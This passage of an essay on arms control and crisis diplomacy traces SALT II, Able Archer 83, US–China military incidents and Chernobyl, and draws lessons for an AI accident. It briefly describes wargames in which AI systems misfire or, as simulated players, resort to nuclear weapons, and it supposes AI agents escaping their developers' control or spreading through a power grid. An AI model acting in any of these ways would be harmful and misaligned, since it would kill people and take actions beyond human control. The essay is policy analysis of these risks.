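The substance of SALT II survived. Reagan had denounced the treaty, but in 1982 he said that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both sides stayed close to its main limits, although the Soviet Union never made the final cut of about 250 launchers and each government accused the other of breaking some of the rules. The United States did not deliberately exceed a limit until November 1986. The limits required little sacrifice because they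 were near what each side already had, and the most important ones could be checked by satellite.

Within a year of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Americans had elected Reagan, who promised to rearm. In January 1985, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, the US and Soviet foreign ministers met in Geneva to restart nuclear talks that had been suspended for over a year. The two governments were in an arms race throughout the five years between the invasion and that meeting, but they kept to most of the limits in SALT II, a treaty neither had ratified.

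### The autumn of 1983

The talks were suspended because relations between the superpowers deteriorated in 1983, their worst year of the decade. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile defence programme. In November NATO was due to begin deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. A Soviet general likened them to a "cocked pistol" at Moscow's temple.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. According to Brookings, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs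 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83.

The evidence for real Soviet alarm comes mainly from an American report. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel with access to secret files, concluded after more than 75 interviews that the United States might have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a 12-year campaign to declassify it. The board counted more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights during the exercise. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and the Warsaw Pact suspended all other military flights for a week, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

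Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, saw signs of this activity and decided against an American alert. In a 1989 memorandum, he wrote that one Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and asked what might have happened if his own side had started to do the same. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the State Department published the memorandum in its official history in 2021 and has since quietly removed it.

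Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise, but the 1983 version had new features. NATO tried new message formats, staffs simulated each step from normal readiness to general alert, and some crews taxied aircraft carrying dummy warheads out of their hangars. Earlier that autumn, 19,000 American soldiers had flown to Europe under radio silence. In February 1984, a Soviet colonel wrote in a confidential military journal that NATO's recent exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack.

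The historian Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, replies with documents from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that its nuclear part was for training and did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. A spy inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers monitoring the alliance's nuclear-release circuits believed they would recognise a real order. The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, whereas frightened commanders would have kept it going.

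The strongest evidence in Miles's article concerns the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was lost, but when it met four days after Able Archer, it discussed only domestic business.

Miles traces most of the story back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Gordievsky linked the exercise to RYaN, a Soviet project to detect signs of a Western first strike. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and officials did not complete its list of warning signs until 1986. The finished list had 292 items, including full car parks at government offices and the mass slaughter of livestock.

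Neither side's evidence is complete. The American board inferred what Soviet leaders thought from what Soviet units did, Miles relies partly on officials who had reason to remember themselves as calm, and the KGB's archives remain closed. The two accounts also conflict less than their titles suggest, since Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their alert level. The Politburo probably never considered striking first, but commanders in Germany could still have responded to each other's precautions until one of them made a mistake, which was the danger that worried Perroots.

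Distrust of machines may have contributed to Soviet restraint. The General Staff accepted Petrov's judgment at once. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American computers had often mistaken flocks of geese for missiles, and thought his own government should be equally sceptical of similar Soviet systems. Officers who had come to rely on an AI warning system because it was nearly always right might not allow for the possibility that it was wrong.

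### Reagan, Gorbachev and the 1987 treaty

The war scare was largely imaginary, but it still influenced Reagan. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, finds Miles convincing and suggests that this influence may be the real importance of Able Archer. Reagan came to believe that Soviet leaders had been afraid, which was part of why he sought steadier relations. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should tell them no one in America intended it. In June 1984, after reading a CIA summary of Soviet preparations, he called the events "really scary".

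But Reagan was worried about nuclear war before Able Archer. He had called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in the "evil empire" speech. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy a town in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Officials planning Able Archer kept Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it so as not to alarm Moscow, which they would not have done if they had thought the Soviets were calm. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later gave a less flattering account, in which Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that should not bother Americans or pretending to be afraid. The diary deserves more weight because Reagan wrote it at the time, though he may well have held both opinions in the same month.

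Reagan's softer tone did not produce a treaty by itself. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe in late November 1983, as new American missiles began to arrive there, and a year later the two governments were still not negotiating about nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, who had told an American visitor in June 1983 that war could come through miscalculation, died in February 1984. His successor was also ill and died after 13 months in office. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985 and met Reagan that November. In December 1987 they signed the treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases.

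Reagan had proposed the treaty's central idea in November 1981, two years before Able Archer, and Moscow had rejected it. The Soviet position changed under Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons so that he could repair the economy. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on American missile defence. An essay published by E-International Relations also credits the European peace movements. But those movements had failed to stop the deployments in 1983, when Moscow was counting on them to do so, so the change of leader looks like the larger cause.

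Gorbachev was a Politburo member close to Andropov in November 1983, but he later said that Able Archer had never come to his attention. It can hardly have led the Soviets to agree to the treaty. The scare may have helped make Reagan ready to work with a Soviet leader, but it did not produce a willing one.

Some smaller measures were more closely tied to the events of that autumn and, like the 1963 hotline, addressed specific problems that a crisis had exposed. In late November 1983 the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed as the Korean airliner had. Two years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to connect their air-traffic controllers in the North Pacific, even though Washington and Moscow had each blamed the other for the 269 deaths. In 1989 the superpowers promised to warn each other of major nuclear exercises.

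### Why the outcomes differed

Neither danger alone nor existing talks explain the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis. After an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, nearly a decade passed before the next serious attempt at arms control, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009). The Berlin blockade and the Korean War both took place in that decade. The superpowers had far better channels for talks in 1979 than in 1962 and had finished negotiating an arms control treaty, but the invasion of Afghanistan did not lead to similar agreements.

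The explanation that best fits the different outcomes is what the leaders learned from each crisis, and whether both learned it at about the same time. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each concluded that they had nearly lost control of events, and both stayed in office long enough to act on it. Sputnik persuaded Americans that the Soviet Union was strong, and the invasion of Afghanistan persuaded them that it was aggressive, either of which gave them a reason to arm. In 1983 Reagan seems to have recognised a shared danger, but until 1985 no Soviet leader was both healthy enough and willing to make a deal.

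Historians usually infer what leaders learned by looking at what they did next, so this explanation can be made to fit almost any case. It is more reliable where a record from the time survives, such as Reagan's diary or Khrushchev's letter of 28 October 1962.

The lessons leaders drew from all three crises affected policy before anyone could check them. The missile gap did not exist, Carter was probably wrong about the Gulf, and Reagan seems to have overestimated the panic in Moscow. The missiles built to close the supposed gap outlasted belief in it by decades. After an AI crisis, too, what each government believes in the first few weeks may matter more than what investigators establish a year later.

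## Military incidents between the United States and China

No crisis between the United States and China has been as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis or produced a treaty like the test ban. Since 1995 the two countries have quarrelled over missiles near Taiwan, a bombed embassy, a collision in the air, a politician's visit and a balloon. Each time, one government or both cut off some of the contacts meant to keep such quarrels under control. The breaks lasted from a few months to well over a year, and the agreements that followed mostly restored or slightly extended those contacts.

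### Missiles near Taiwan

In May 1995 the Clinton administration gave Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects when other governments treat Taiwan's leaders as heads of state. The US secretary of state had recently told his Chinese counterpart that such a visit would not fit American policy, but Congress had voted for it almost unanimously. China recalled its ambassador and postponed a trip to Washington by its defence minister, Chi Haotian. In July it fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan.

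The ambassador returned in the autumn, but the crisis resumed in March 1996, when Chinese missiles landed near Taiwan's two main ports shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. This time Washington postponed Chi's visit, and he arrived in December 1996, 18 months late. Diplomats kept talking throughout. Liu Huaqiu, a senior Chinese foreign-policy official, was in Washington as the March tests began, and the US secretary of defense warned him in person.

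In January 1998 the two governments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which committed their officers to regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air but set no rules for what ships or aircraft should do when they met. The crisis was probably one reason for the agreement, but not the only one, because an American carrier group and a Chinese submarine had already had a tense encounter in the Yellow Sea in October 1994.

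The crisis had a clearer effect on armaments. China could not seriously threaten the carriers, and in December 1996 it ordered two Russian destroyers with missiles designed to sink such ships. The Soviet Union had similarly built up its arms after its retreat over Cuba.

### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had meant to target a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away, but had the wrong location. Few people in China believed the bombing was a mistake, because the United States was known for its precise weapons and good maps. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and trapped the ambassador inside for days.

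Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, did not take a call from Clinton until 14 May, a week after the bombing. China suspended military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights. Senior defence talks resumed in January 2000, after about eight months. By then the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the embassy building, and China had agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic property. These steps did not make another accident less likely. In November 1999 the two governments agreed terms for China's entry to the World Trade Organization, so Beijing could evidently punish Washington in one area while bargaining with it in another.

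On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, knew many Chinese commanders personally, but nobody answered his calls in the first hours. The 1998 agreement did not help either, because it provided for meetings but did not cover emergencies.

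China had demanded an apology, and the United States had refused to accept blame for the collision. The crisis ended with a carefully worded letter in which Prueher wrote that his government was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the plane's landing without clearance. The Chinese government told its public that this was an apology, but the US government told Americans it was not. China returned the disassembled aircraft in July.

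The United States imposed the longer break in military contact after the Hainan collision. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, restricted exchanges with the Chinese armed forces, and formal defence talks did not resume until December 2002, about 20 months after the collision. Officers from both sides did discuss the incident in September 2001, at a special meeting in Guam under the 1998 agreement. The meeting opened two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, which did more to improve relations than anything the two sides had learned from the collision. The two countries opened a telephone line between their defence ministries in 2008 and adopted common rules of behaviour for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015, too long after the collision for it to have been more than a distant cause.

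### The silence of 2022–23

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China held large military exercises around the island and fired missiles over it. On 5 August it also cancelled three sets of military talks, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement, and suspended cooperation in five other areas. One was climate change, which was unrelated to Taiwan and known to be important to the US government.

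In Bali in November 2022, the two presidents agreed to resume climate talks after a three-month suspension. The defence ministers met in Cambodia that month, but regular military talks had still not resumed when a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023 and drifted across the country. The United States called it a spying device, while China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course.

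US Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, and on 4 February a fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the defence ministers, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue. Blinken made his trip in June, but China rejected a formal meeting of defence ministers that month, partly because its minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions that Washington would not lift.

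Joe Biden and Xi Jinping restored military contacts when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, more than 15 months after Beijing had cut them off. They essentially agreed to resume the talks that existed before Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, and added cooperation against fentanyl and a dialogue on AI.

Dangerous encounters continued while contact was cut off. In October 2023 the Pentagon, which had an interest in publishing a large number, said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. The increase began before August 2022, so the loss of contact did not cause it. None of these encounters ended in a collision, but if one had, the two governments would have had even less contact for managing the crisis than they had in 2001.

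### Why Beijing closes channels

American officials and researchers tend to see military channels as a safety measure that is most useful when relations are worst. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* in July 2023, during a long break in military talks. The report urged Washington to keep pursuing crisis-management arrangements with China "despite persistent challenges".

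The usual Chinese view is that dialogue depends on decent relations, so continuing it after an insult would suggest that the insult did not matter. Chinese analysts also object that a hotline mainly benefits the Americans, because it lets them continue their patrols at less risk. Chinese officials have reportedly compared it to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel at Tsinghua University, has long argued that the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating so close to China. In Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu similarly suggested that countries could avoid incidents by keeping their warships and fighters away from other countries' waters and airspace.

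This reasoning is coherent, because some fear of an accident helps a state keep its rival away, and anything that reduces the fear weakens the deterrent. But the record suggests that closing channels achieves little. American patrols continued throughout the 2022–23 closure, and Washington restored contact without promising to reduce them or to stop its politicians from visiting Taiwan. The tactic may serve Chinese leaders better at home, where it shows anger without the risks of using force.

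Not all Chinese scholars defend the practice. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, argues for ways to communicate about AI incidents even without trust. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao blames the lack of trust partly on talk of a race, which makes it politically hard to propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage. Xiao shares LaRoche's worry about AI accidents that look like attacks, and adds that automated systems would leave less time to tell the two apart. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the American think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), similarly proposes a standing channel so that leaders can learn whether a signal reflects policy, a machine error or manipulation by someone else.

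Washington has also cut contact to show disapproval, as it did when it postponed Blinken's trip. It suspended military exchanges after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, put off Chi's visit in 1996, restricted exchanges in 2001 and withdrew an invitation to a naval exercise in 2018. The main difference is that American governments have generally kept asking for urgent calls during a crisis, while Chinese governments have also refused those calls, at least for the first hours or days.

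If an American AI system harmed China, Chinese officials might therefore be too angry to answer a call on the planned channel for AI incidents, even though the call would explain what had happened. Embassies and leaders have always re-established contact eventually, and in 2001 they did so within a day. But a day may be too long if AI agents are still spreading through a power grid.

### Talks on AI in a calmer period

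The two governments' first steps on AI came when relations were improving. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the dialogue that Biden and Xi had announced the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

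The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed six months later. The two governments had already announced joint climate targets in 2014 and an agreement on commercial cyber-espionage in 2015, so China Focus greatly exaggerates when it calls the statement more than they had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years.

Both governments could easily endorse the Lima statement, since neither wanted software to start a nuclear war. The statement is also vague. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that the nuclear powers have no agreed definition of keeping a "human in the loop" and no way to hold one another to it. An officer may formally make the decision while depending on AI for everything he knows about the attack. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, discusses the agreement in ChinaTalk's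 *Nukes and AI*. He recalls that nuclear specialists generally wondered why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems.

Relations were calmer in 2024 but still tense. In July China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and those talks were still suspended when Xi agreed to a statement on nuclear weapons in November. China could easily withhold a series of meetings between officials, but Xi could make an exception for a single sentence at a summit that both presidents wanted to go well.

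Neither step followed an AI accident or scare, which is evidence against the idea that Washington and Beijing will discuss AI only after a disaster. But the earlier crises contributed indirectly. Biden and Xi met in November 2023 largely to repair relations after Pelosi's visit and the balloon, and leaders at such meetings look for new things to announce. A dialogue on AI was convenient because it was topical and committed them to very little.

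### The Hoover wargame

No AI system killed anyone in these crises. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has simulated such a case in a wargame where an AI-enabled defence system misfires during a confrontation near Taiwan. The original sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to *AI GONE AWRY Game* by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, a record in the Hoover archives. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 players in 48 teams. The players had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, and most brought an American perspective.

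*U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the Hoover Institution's briefing for players, sets the crisis in 2026. The United States announces a package of missiles for Taiwan that will require up to 1,000 American advisers on the island. China rehearses an invasion, and Washington sends an aircraft carrier group. Chinese militia boats, nominally civilian vessels under state direction, crowd around the American ships and fire light weapons at a helicopter carrying guards to a damaged destroyer. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back, but his crews are overworked and their defences cannot keep up.

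The commander asks to switch on a new system that links all the ships' defences, tells friend from foe and chooses targets. It can wait for a human to approve each shot or fire by itself, and is 25–30% more effective in the second mode. The players are deputies to cabinet members and other senior officials, and must advise the president. His priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation with China.

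In the first of two moves, the teams recommended a response to the crisis and rules for using the AI system. The organisers told some teams that the system was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and varied how well trained the crew was. In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese militia members. China then either sought to escalate or tried to preserve the status quo, and the teams had to respond.

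The system's accuracy and the crew's training made no detectable difference to what the teams recommended, but China's attitude did. Lamparth and colleagues also classified the possible actions as aggressive or de-escalatory. Teams that were aggressive in the first move had a 0.94 probability of being aggressive in the second. For teams that first chose de-escalation, the probability of aggression in the second move was still 0.65, plus or minus about 0.14.

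So most of the cautious teams became more aggressive after their own side's weapon killed people by mistake. The researchers do not explain why. The president's priorities may be part of the reason. Avoiding escalation came last on his list, and a team that expected China to retaliate would want to protect American crews first.

Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, played a version of the game in Washington in autumn 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). This time the players acted as Chinese generals advising Xi, and the AI system was China's. The system had reportedly been 95% accurate in tests, and Keating's team switched it on but required a human to approve every shot. A few days later it opened fire on an American ship and killed some people on board. American politicians and journalists demanded revenge, US ships began to patrol with Taiwan's navy, and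 Chinese intelligence reported that Donald Trump was close to an alliance with Taiwan that would put American troops on the island.

Every group in that session kept a human in the loop, however bad the crisis became. Keating said in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI*, a 2026 podcast by Anderson, Keating and Patja, that players saw automation as a form of escalation. A former commander of US nuclear forces had similarly told him that he would recommend a much more aggressive American nuclear posture if North Korea handed its launch decisions to a machine. These reactions count in favour of the Lima statement, which is vague but gives each side some reassurance that the other has not handed over its own launch decisions.

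### The limits of the game

The organisers designed the game so that the misfire happens whatever the players choose, although Keating's article reads as though the generals' decision to switch the system on led to the deaths. The game can therefore show how people react to such an accident, but not how likely one is or whether human approval would prevent it.

The finding about accuracy and training is also weaker than it looks, because the 48 teams were spread over eight versions of the scenario, leaving only about six teams for each. A large effect would probably have shown up, but a moderate one could easily have been missed. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* criticizes wargaming for routinely having small samples and uncontrolled variables. The Hoover game is good by that standard, because most wargames are played far fewer times.

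Researchers have tried using language models to make up for the shortage of players. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 play the same game, with a single model writing the discussion for a whole team. The models' choices matched those of the human teams on roughly half of the possible actions, but their discussions were far too agreeable. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. Newer models may do better. But in the War on the Rocks article, AI players avoided war until the designers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. The AI players then used nuclear weapons. The article is based on only a few runs, but they suggest that designers can change the outcome without meaning to.

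No Chinese generals took part in Keating's session, and the American staffers may have played the Chinese as they would have behaved themselves. Americans also played the Chinese team in a separate game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). That team attacked two groups of Taiwanese islands when an AI system advised the other side, but backed down against human opponents who seemed readier to fight. *Artificial Instinct* warns that real Chinese leaders might have chosen differently.

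Games are more useful for studying how people reason. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a game played once or twice is valuable largely for showing how and why players reach their decisions. Keating's account is good evidence of this kind. His team felt overwhelmed by the number of ships and aircraft, which made the AI system attractive even though they did not fully trust it. Real commanders would be under greater pressure and might have less patience with a procedure that slowed their defences.

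The game also focuses on an AI system that fires weapons, but the mistake might come earlier, in the information given to commanders. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model in spring 2026 to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have caught that error, because the people approving the shots would have believed the report.

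The biggest gap in the organisers' version is that China's response to the misfire comes from a script, so no team had to find out whether Beijing would accept that the deaths were an accident. That problem recurs in the real crises. After the Belgrade bombing, most Chinese people did not believe the American explanation, and Jiang waited a week before taking Clinton's call. To test whether an incident channel would help, the organisers would need a second team, preferably of Chinese players, that could decide for itself whether to answer.

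## Chernobyl and the idea of an AI warning shot

The Chernobyl nuclear explosion in April 1986 led within five months to two binding treaties, which both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. One requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how they can help each other afterwards. People who expect an AI accident to serve as a warning shot that brings governments together therefore often cite Chernobyl. But the treaties drew on work that had begun after an earlier accident, and they required little of the governments that signed them.

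### From the explosion to the treaties

On the night of 25–26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could power essential equipment until the emergency generators started. To keep the test going, they withdrew most of the reactor's control rods and switched off some safety systems, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (International Atomic Energy Agency). The reactor's power then rose within seconds to about a hundred times its normal level, and two explosions tore it open. The wind carried radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation and Sweden had asked for an explanation.

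The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in Tokyo a week later. Their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986) criticised Moscow for failing to provide information and called for a convention on reporting accidents "with the least possible delay". Ronald Reagan accused the Soviets of a cover-up, but other leaders were reluctant to turn the accident into an East–West quarrel, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

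Mikhail Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May. He criticised the West harshly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*, but he also made four proposals. A cable from the US embassy in Moscow, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Gorbachev Speeches*, lists them, including a system for reporting reactor accidents and a special conference at the IAEA. The White House replied the same day that his suggestions deserved "the most serious consideration" (Speakes, 1986, *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes*). In a letter to Margaret Thatcher at the end of May, Gorbachev (1986) suggested putting these duties into one or more international conventions.

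The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, had already flown to Moscow and become the first foreigner to inspect the site, from the air. On 21 May the agency's board decided to have two conventions drafted, one on notification and one on assistance. Experts from 62 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, began work in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and 50 countries signed at once. The notification convention needed the consent of only three countries and took effect a month later. The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

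### Why the treaties came so quickly

Fallout had landed on both sides of the Cold War divide, so governments in East and West had to deal with contaminated food and frightened citizens. Nobody could seriously dispute which country it came from. The cause of the accident was less clear, and investigators at first blamed mainly the operators but later gave more weight to faults in the reactor's design. Governments could agree to warn their neighbours without settling that question.

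The IAEA gave the rivals somewhere to negotiate. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had both nuclear engineers and people who could draft treaties. Few other bodies would have served as well. A veto could have blocked action in the UN Security Council, and the Soviet Union did not belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had its own nuclear agency.

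The agency also had existing guidelines to build on. After a reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Blix's predecessor, Sigvard Eklund, had recommended conventions on the same two subjects, notification and assistance. The board turned him down because it thought guidelines would be enough. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* dates the resulting guidelines to 1984 and 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), Soviet experts helped write the ones on reporting accidents, which became the basis of the new convention. As with the test ban of 1963, the final talks went quickly only after years of earlier work.

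Soviet politics was opening up unevenly. Gorbachev had been in power for just over a year and was calling for glasnost, or openness. Yet the foreign ministry answered an American inquiry by saying that tourists could safely visit Kiev, which the embassy called disingenuous at best. In late August, Soviet experts in Vienna spoke frankly about most of the faults in the reactor and its operation. Negotiators had finished both drafts ten days earlier, so the experts' frankness cannot explain the texts, though it may have made signing easier. Gorbachev's proposals in May were probably more important, because they committed him to an agreement before the drafting began.

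Governments also wanted to protect nuclear power. Japan, which hosted the G7 summit, had references to "radiation" and "concerns" deleted from a draft of the leaders' statement, as The Japan Times (2017) reported from declassified Japanese records. In Vienna, several delegations said the conventions would help restore public confidence in nuclear energy. The conventions were much easier to sign because they let every country keep its reactors.

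### What the treaties left out

Under the notification convention, a government has to report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. It can ask other governments to keep the information confidential. The convention excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to report any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Under the assistance convention, each country decides for itself whether to help. "This was the common denominator that was achievable today," Blix told reporters.

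The notification convention probably would not have made Moscow speak sooner in April. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, said officials had been slow to disclose the accident because they had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would leave the country. This was a convenient excuse, but if it was true, the new duty to report would not have applied in the first hours. The Netherlands had suggested voluntary reports of any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant. An AI agreement would need something similar. If the duty to report began only when runaway AI agents reached a foreign network, the developer might not know that it had begun. It would be safer to require a report whenever a system escaped its developer's control.

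The treaties did not provide compensation for past damage or make reactors safer. Western European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Moscow refused to consider paying. The IAEA's safety standards remained voluntary. Work on a nuclear safety convention began in 1992, but its drafters left out the detailed standards because they expected those standards to change.

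Chernobyl's effect on US–Soviet relations is hard to isolate. In the May speech, Gorbachev cited the accident in extending a Soviet halt to nuclear tests and invited Reagan to join it, but the United States kept testing. A year after the accident, the two governments were close to their treaty on missiles in Europe, though there were other reasons for it. Five years after the accident, the Soviet Union was near collapse. The conventions prompted by the accident outlasted the Soviet Union, and the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties to the notification convention.

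### Accidents that changed less

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Very little radiation escaped and nobody was physically injured, but the accident frightened people throughout the West. Countries cancelled 14 orders for nuclear plants that year and placed only eight. American companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults. Foreign governments studied the accident and improved training, but France, West Germany, Canada and Britain insisted that safety was ultimately a national responsibility. According to Fischer, the Soviet nuclear industry seems to have learned almost nothing from the accident.

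In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the IAEA already existed and its head was asking for new conventions. Governments accepted them only in 1986, after fallout from Chernobyl had crossed borders and the Soviet government had kept quiet about it. Three Mile Island therefore failed as a warning shot at the time, but the guidelines written after it made the response to Chernobyl possible.

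The March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which followed an earthquake and tsunami, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl (*Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*, Diplomatic Courier, 2011). This time the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Much of the fallout drifted over the Pacific, and treaties on warning and assistance were already in force, so the accident did not reveal a gap in international rules as obvious as the one Chernobyl had. Stronger rules would have had to cover how each country ran its own reactors, and governments had resisted such rules since the 1970s.

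COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these accidents, killing at least 15 million people by common estimates. The World Health Organization (WHO) had existed for more than 70 years when the pandemic began, yet its members did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021 and adopted one only in 2025. The United States stayed out. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement and left important questions about sharing pathogens unresolved. Scientists shared genetic data and developed vaccines quickly, but rich countries bought up most of the early doses.

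COVID-19 is the closest of these comparisons to an AI accident between the United States and China, because it involved the same two governments. They never agreed on whether the virus had jumped from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory, and each accused the other of hiding the truth. In 1986 the Soviet Union admitted within days that the fallout was its own. If it could have plausibly denied this, the talks in Vienna might have been much more like those on the pandemic.

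### The ozone treaty and Kingdon's model

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required more than the Chernobyl conventions because it made companies stop selling profitable products. Scientists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry fought regulation for a decade. In 1985 researchers reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and the public could picture the problem as an "ozone hole".

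By that time the United Nations Environment Programme had been preparing an agreement for years. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs and the strongest opponent of limits, was working on substitutes it hoped to sell and came out in favour of limits. Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation, but his secretary of state, George Shultz, supported a strong treaty. The negotiators agreed on modest cuts that later meetings could tighten. Countries have since phased out about 98% of the production of these chemicals. The shock of 1985 was useful because a treaty and substitutes for CFCs were already being developed.

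The American political scientist John Kingdon's model of policy change fits this sequence well. He described three "streams" that usually run separately. In the first, people come to see something as a problem, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists work out proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, which includes public opinion, changes of leader and the strength of interest groups. Major change becomes possible when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody has to be ready to connect the streams before the window closes, and Blix did much of this in 1986.

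Kingdon developed the model from American domestic policy, where one government decides. A treaty between the United States and China needs a policy window to be open in both countries at once.

The historical cases suggest that five conditions help a warning shot lead to an international agreement: an existing body that can draft it, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and a solution that is ready to use.

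| Event | Existing body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
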